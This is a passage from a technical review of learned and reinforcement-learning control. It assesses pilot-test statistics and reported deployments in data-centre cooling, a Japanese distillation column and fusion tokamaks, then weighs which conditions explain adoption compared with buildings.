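| True saving | Within half the saving, 68% confidence | 80% chance of detecting a saving at 95% confidence | Within half the saving, 95% confidence |
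|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 days | 53 days | 103 days |
| 5% | 107 days | 210 days | 411 days |

Detecting a saving half as large takes a pilot four times as long, because the uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the number of days. The durations in the table assume an error of 8.6%, the lowest the team measured on later periods. The highest was 13.1%, which would make every duration about 2.3 times as long.

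Even these figures may be optimistic. *Evaluation of Methods to Assess the Uncertainty in Estimated Energy Savings* tested Guideline 14 and another standard method on data from 69 commercial buildings and found that the methods tend to underestimate the uncertainty, especially with hourly models. The formula also covers only random error. If the hotel opens a new restaurant during the pilot, more days of data will not separate the restaurant's effect on energy use from the controller's.

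Switching between the old and new controllers avoids much of this problem, because a new restaurant affects both. *Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification for switchable control retrofits* studies a version that chooses the next controller at random, so that neither regularly gets the easier days. The Center for the Built Environment reports that a test of this approach in a Chicago building gave faster and more accurate results than existing methods. The hotel team plans to alternate controllers daily. Analysts still have to account for heat left in the walls from the previous controller's run, and the old controller has to stay in working order.

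Piloting a controller in a few rooms limits the harm that a bad policy can do, but it also tends to overstate the savings, as in the field tests of partial control, because heat moves between rooms. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) derives the size of this error mathematically. In the extreme case, where the policy controls only interior rooms with no direct thermal contact with the outdoors, none of the apparent savings are real. The paper proposes estimating the true savings from temperatures in the controlled and adjacent rooms, without a baseline.

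A meter for the whole building would include any extra cooling in the neighbouring rooms, but it would also dilute the effect. If the policy controls a tenth of the hotel's cooling load and saves 10% there, the hotel saves 1%. By the same formula, meeting even the 68% criterion would then take more than seven years.

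## Learned control in data centres, chemical plants and fusion experiments

Learned controllers have also run outside ordinary buildings, in some cases for longer than any building trial described so far. The best-known examples control data-centre cooling, a distillation column in Japan and the magnets of experimental fusion machines. These systems share only some of an office building's difficulties, so they can help test explanations for why learned control is rare in buildings.

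### Two server rooms run from old logs

In a server room, racks stand between cold aisles, where air enters the servers, and hot aisles, where it leaves. Units along the walls blow air over coils of chilled water and into the cold aisles. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in two rooms of a commercial data centre in China, which compared a policy with the separate feedback loops that normally run these units. Room A had 11 units and about 550 kW of servers, and Room B had 10 units and about 610 kW.

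Every five minutes, the policy set the fan speed and water valve of each unit it controlled. The team trained it without a simulator, on 20 months of logs from Room A and 15 months from Room B. The reward penalised valve opening, air temperatures near or above their limits, and the cube of fan speed, because fan power scales with that cube.

Like most records of feedback control, the logs contained little variety. Training therefore maximised, in simplified form,

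λ Q(s, a) − (a − a_log)² − inconsistency

Q is the expected return and λ sets its weight. The second term penalises departures from the logged action a_log. The third compares two learned models, one predicting forwards in time and the other backwards. If the forward model predicts that an action will warm an aisle by 0.3 °C, the backward model, starting from the warmer aisle, should predict that it was 0.3 °C cooler before. Disagreement suggests that the models' predictions for that action are unreliable, so the policy avoids it. The comparison can catch some bad extrapolation, but both models could agree and still be wrong.

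The data centre's operator limited the policy to four units per room at first, then allowed six and finally all of them. Units outside the test stayed on their old control loops. Before each live run, the team used off-policy evaluation and inspected the proposed actions. The software also averaged each command with the previous four. This prevented sudden jumps, but a change in the policy's output took 20 minutes to reach the units in full, which is slow for a room that can overheat within minutes.

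The table gives the energy the cooling units used, as a percentage of the energy the servers used.

| | Old loops, May | Policy on 4 units, May | Policy on 6 units, September | Policy on all units, autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 4.3–4.4 | 3.6–3.7 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Room B | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.9 |

Zhan and colleagues report savings of 14 to 21%, but the baseline for each room covers only 14 daytime hours in May. Cooler water or different server loads in autumn could explain part of the later gains. A fairer comparison comes from four units in Room B. The policy ran them for two weeks from 17 June, and the old loops ran them for the next two weeks. The policy used less energy at every level of server load.

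Temperatures stayed within their limits throughout more than 2,000 hours of tests, or about 83 days. By the rule of three, this rules out only daily failure rates above about 1 in 28, at 95% confidence.

The savings cover only the air-cooling units, not the chillers, pumps and cooling towers. The policy slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly, which could have moved some of the work to the pumps. But pump speed and water temperature stayed steady in the two handovers the team checked, so any such shift was probably small.

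Most of the saving came with the first four units the policy controlled. In Room A, controlling these four cut the total energy use of all eleven units by about 16%. If the units draw equal power and the other seven did not change, those four used about 44% less energy. Fan power varies roughly with the cube of speed, so running the fans only 18% slower would save that much. A technician might have achieved some of this by turning the fans down, but in the production rooms the team compared the policy only with the default control loops.

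The team compared more methods on a testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit. Two other RL methods, one of them a widely used offline method, let the cold aisle exceed its temperature limit, so offline training doesn't make a policy safe by itself. Multiplying the temperature penalty by five or ten changed the energy ratio by less than 5%. This reward was therefore much less sensitive than the one in the simulated Brussels house, though each run lasted only six hours.

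Global Data Solutions, which employs four of the paper's authors, partly funded the work. The paper covers tests up to December 2024 and doesn't report that the operator adopted the policy permanently.

### Airflow at Meta, then liquid

Zhan and colleagues argue that policies trained in simulators have had hardly any success in real data centres. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes an exception. Since 2021, a policy has set the supply airflow at one of Meta's data-centre regions, while the BMS still controls temperature and humidity.

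Training starts from recorded conditions. The program tries many airflows in a physics simulator, keeps the pairs of conditions and actions that earn the most reward, and trains the policy to reproduce them.

Meta reports that the policy cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average, and that temperatures stayed within their permitted range. Because fan power varies with the cube of airflow, a 20% saving requires only about 7% less air. Meta gives no uncertainty for its figures and doesn't explain how it corrected for weather and server load. In September 2024, it was extending the method to its other existing data centres.

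The simulator was accurate, but not unusually so. Meta (2022) tested it on 24 random dates and found an average error of 1.3 °F (0.7 °C) in supply-air temperature. Goldfeder and colleagues achieved a smaller error of 0.56 °C for an office building, although the two figures are for different kinds of temperature.

According to Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026), most of the company's newest AI data centres now pump a mixture of water and glycol through the servers. A policy that sets airflow can't control such a system, so engineers would have to build a new simulator and train a new policy, even if the same method still works.

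Phaidra (2026), which sells control software, claims to have done this for liquid cooling. Its RL agent adjusts the setpoints of the units that distribute coolant. When thousands of processors start a job together, the coolant takes minutes to warm, and an ordinary feedback loop responds only once it does. The agent responds to the rise in electrical power within ten seconds. Phaidra says that temperature overshoots were 75 to 80% smaller than with well-tuned feedback loops, and that CoreWeave, a cloud company, is extending the agent across its liquid-cooled sites.

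In the comparison, the agent had a power reading that the loops lacked. An engineer could add that reading to a conventional loop with a simple formula, a technique called feed-forward control. Without a test against such a loop, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from learning.

### Did Google's system use reinforcement learning?

Google did not mention RL in its early descriptions of its data-centre cooling system, though people often cite the system as the first big success of RL in cooling. In 2016, DeepMind announced a system that recommended settings to the operators. Neural networks trained on old sensor data predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data centre's total energy to the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not break a limit. DeepMind claimed a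 40% cut in cooling energy, equal to 15% of all energy not used for computing. It illustrated this with one typical day of testing and promised to publish the details.

Two years later the system took direct control. Gamble and Gao explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) that operators had found the recommendations too laborious to carry out by hand. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud predicted the results of possible actions, and the program chose the action predicted to use the least energy within the safety limits. The local control system then checked the action again before carrying it out. The plant could return smoothly to its old rules if the program broke a limit or an operator intervened.

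Gamble and Gao report that efficiency, measured as the power needed per unit of cooling, was 12% better than a historical baseline at launch and about 30% better after nine months. Because the baseline was historical, repairs, new equipment or different loads could have contributed to the gains. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported the handover but relied on Google for the results. Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and DeepMind Take 2 AI to Control Google's Data Center Cooling* (2018) noted that much of the data remained unpublished.

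The best evidence for the RL label is in a later paper, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, written partly by DeepMind staff. It describes its "core RL algorithm" as similar to the one in Google's data centres. The algorithm alternates between learning to predict energy use and choosing actions. RL researchers call these steps policy evaluation and policy improvement, but an engineer could equally call them prediction and optimisation. The 2018 system therefore probably counts as RL under a broad definition. The case for the 2016 system is much weaker because people decided which recommendations to follow.

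Researchers use the term "reinforcement learning" loosely, as a separate Google project shows. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) calls the project's server-floor controller both an RL agent and MPC. A reviewer's report published by NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, describes the work as an application of MPC. The controller learned a linear model of the server floor and used it to plan every 30 seconds.

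The project's most useful result came when Lazic and colleagues compared two controllers. One used a model fitted to three hours of data, collected while the program moved every fan and valve in small random steps within a range known to be safe. The other used a model fitted to a week of logs from the old loops, 56 times as much data. When both held temperature and pressure close to target, the controller with the three-hour model cost about 7% less in power and water. Each controller ran for only about a day, but the result agrees with the earlier argument that little can be learned about a plant from steady operation.

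Google reports an average PUE of 1.09 for its data centres in 2025. That figure reflects every efficiency measure the company has taken, so it doesn't show how much learned control contributes or whether the 2018 system is still running.

### A distillation column that operators ran by hand

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, supplies nearly all the evidence about the chemical plant. The plant, in Yokkaichi, belonged to the chemical company JSR and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. One of its distillation columns separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at almost the same temperature. The liquid level in the column must stay steady, but weather and other disturbances change it. The plant's automatic controls had failed to manage two important valves, so operators adjusted them by hand.

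Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated customer story, describes how a plant introduced a control algorithm called FKDPP in three stages. The algorithm first learned in a simulator of the plant. Operators then entered its proposed valve positions by hand while engineers refined the policy. In the third stage, it controlled the valves directly. The plant's separate safety instruments stayed in place, and operators could stop the policy and return to normal control.

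The first direct test of AI control at a JSR chemical plant ran from 17 January to 21 February 2022, according to Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant* (2022). Yokogawa (2022) counts this as 840 hours of autonomous control. A revised policy started in April, after a maintenance shutdown. It had run for almost a year when Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant would formally adopt it.

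Yokogawa claims the policy cut steam use by 40%, kept product quality high and reduced operators' workload. It doesn't state the baseline period or how it measured the steam. The comparison is presumably with manual control, which would leave much more room for improvement than a well-tuned automatic system. The customer story describes the policy as still in use, but the story is undated, so it doesn't establish that the policy was running in 2025 or 2026.

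During the 35-day test, operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the policy, because it moved the valves in ways they had not considered. The plant's staff said the operators later became comfortable with it. This is a rare record of the trust problem discussed earlier, although it comes from a supplier's advertisement. Unlike a caretaker responsible for six schools, the operators were on duty, could see what the policy was doing and had someone to ask.

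### Ten thousand decisions a second

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from their atoms. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained policies to control the magnets of TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne, Switzerland. TCV's taller plasmas are unstable and drift into the wall within milliseconds unless constantly corrected.

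The policy read 92 magnetic measurements and set the voltages of 19 coils, 10,000 times a second. It learned entirely in a physics simulator. The team varied uncertain plasma properties during training and used the reward to steer the policy away from conditions the simulator represented poorly. On the real machine, the conventional controller started each discharge and handed control to the policy at a set time.

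In one experiment, the typical error was 0.59% of the target for the plasma current and 0.78 cm for the position of the plasma's edge. Other policies produced several plasma shapes, including two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. Discharges in TCV last a few seconds at most, but the policy makes as many decisions in one second as a building controller acting every five minutes makes in five weeks. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a simulator-trained policy can handle fast, unstable physics, but not that it can cope with worn valves, drifting sensors or a change of season.

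Later work has concentrated on accuracy and on other control tasks. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), Tracey, Michi and colleagues reduced shape errors by up to 65% in simulation and tested the improved policies on TCV. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), Seo, Kim and colleagues trained a policy in a model learned from past experiments and used it on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. The policy adjusted heating power and plasma shape to avoid an instability that can end a discharge. In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced a research partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which was still building its SPARC tokamak. These are all experiments or plans, not routine operation of a power plant.

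TCV was a suitable place to test a learned controller partly because it is a small research machine, where losing the plasma usually ruins only one discharge and the physicists can try again the same day. In a full-size reactor, losing the plasma could damage the wall.

### Five conditions

The table compares these plants with buildings on five conditions that might explain why learned control reached them.

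| Condition | Data centres | Distillation column | Research tokamaks | Buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model quality | Simulator, or models learned from data | Simulator of the plant | Detailed physics, or a model learned from past experiments | From crude to detailed, usually new for each building |
| Instrumentation | Many sensors, direct access to fans and valves | Industrial sensors and valves | Fast sensors, direct access to coils | Often few sensors and indirect commands |
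| Value of the gain | Large across many halls | Steam and operators' time | New experiments | Small in a house, larger on a campus |
| Expert staff | On duty | On duty | Present at each discharge | Often part-time or absent |
| Repeatability | Many similar halls | One column | A few unique machines | Low |

An accurate simulator is neither necessary nor sufficient for RL to succeed, though engineers have few alternatives when the plant is unstable. Rawat concludes that RL's successes depend on accurate simulators, and the TCV experiment fits this. But Zhan and colleagues used no simulator, Lazic and colleagues needed only a linear model, and Meta's simulator was about as accurate as a good office model. In Darmstadt, a policy trained in a detailed simulator lost its savings on the real heating network.

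Instrumentation has a clearer effect. Zhan and colleagues' software wrote fan speeds and valve positions directly to the cooling units. The Indiana controller could only send rounded temperatures to a thermostat, and its learned model became less plausible. Operators of data centres and chemical plants had also paid for sensors before anyone proposed RL, while in a house sensors and connections would take most of the installation work. However, the policy at the Darmstadt factory performed poorly even though the factory was well instrumented.

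The value of the savings depends mostly on how many sites can reuse the method. In the two Chinese server rooms, the policy saved about 12 kW, worth around $11,000 a year at an assumed $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. That would pay for about eleven engineer-days at the rate used earlier, less than it takes to develop such a method. If a company can reuse the work in a hundred similar rooms, the saving exceeds $500,000 a year. The amount saved at one site can't explain why data centres adopted learned control first, because a large office could save more than the two server rooms did. It also can't explain the tokamak experiments, which had no energy bill to reduce.

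Expert staff probably matter in two ways. They notice faults that the software misses, as the column's operators could, and they allow a trial to start with weak evidence because they are ready to stop it. Researchers also watched the trials in Dübendorf and Darmstadt, but a building usually has nobody who will still be responsible for the policy after the researchers leave.

Repeatability matters after the first deployment, because without it the next customer pays for a new simulator and months of refinement. The first deployment doesn't require it, since Yokogawa's policy ran on a single column. The Yokkaichi staff hope to use the method in their polymerisation plant but expect that to be difficult.

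Another possible explanation, which the table does not cover, is that building owners have less need for a new controller than the column's operators did. The operators wanted help because no automatic controller could do the job. A building owner already has rules that keep people tolerably comfortable, so a new controller has to justify its cost through a modest saving.

### The projects nobody reports

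All the cases in this section are at least partial successes, which makes causes hard to separate from coincidences. Suppose engineers try learned control at 200 plants, half with expert staff and half without, and 20 projects succeed in each group. If the expert sites publish half their successes and the others publish a tenth of theirs, readers will see ten successes with experts and two without. Expert staff will appear to make success five times as likely, although in this example they make no difference.

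The published cases could easily overrepresent successes. Google, Meta and university laboratories employ people who publish as part of their work, and Yokogawa and Phaidra have products to sell. A hospital that tries a controller for a month and switches it off has little reason to report it. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that evidence from deployments has not kept up with the sophistication of the algorithms.

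Companies also tend to announce when a system starts but not when it stops. Google's handover in 2018, Meta's rollout in 2024 and CoreWeave's expansion in 2026 were all news at the time. If an operator quietly switched one of these systems off a year later, the public record would not show it.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is the work of DeepMind, Google and Trane in two commercial facilities, because it moved a similar algorithm from data centres into buildings. The algorithm still saved energy, so the physics of building cooling was not the barrier, but the work was harder. Cooling demand in a Google data centre is fairly steady, while in the buildings it changed with occupancy, and the program had to manage several chillers. Training data were also much scarcer, with about 10,000 examples from a month in one of the buildings, compared with more than 80 million in Google's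 data-centre system by July 2018.

This comparison and the cost of connecting each site make it likely that instrumentation, staff and the chance to reuse work affect deployment. The evidence can't show how much each contributes, because the three are usually all present, as in a large data-centre company, or all absent, as in a house. More success stories from large companies won't separate their effects, but a vendor could do so by publishing a list of every site where it began an installation, with the sensors and staff each site had, the cost, and the date and reason if somebody switched the controller off.
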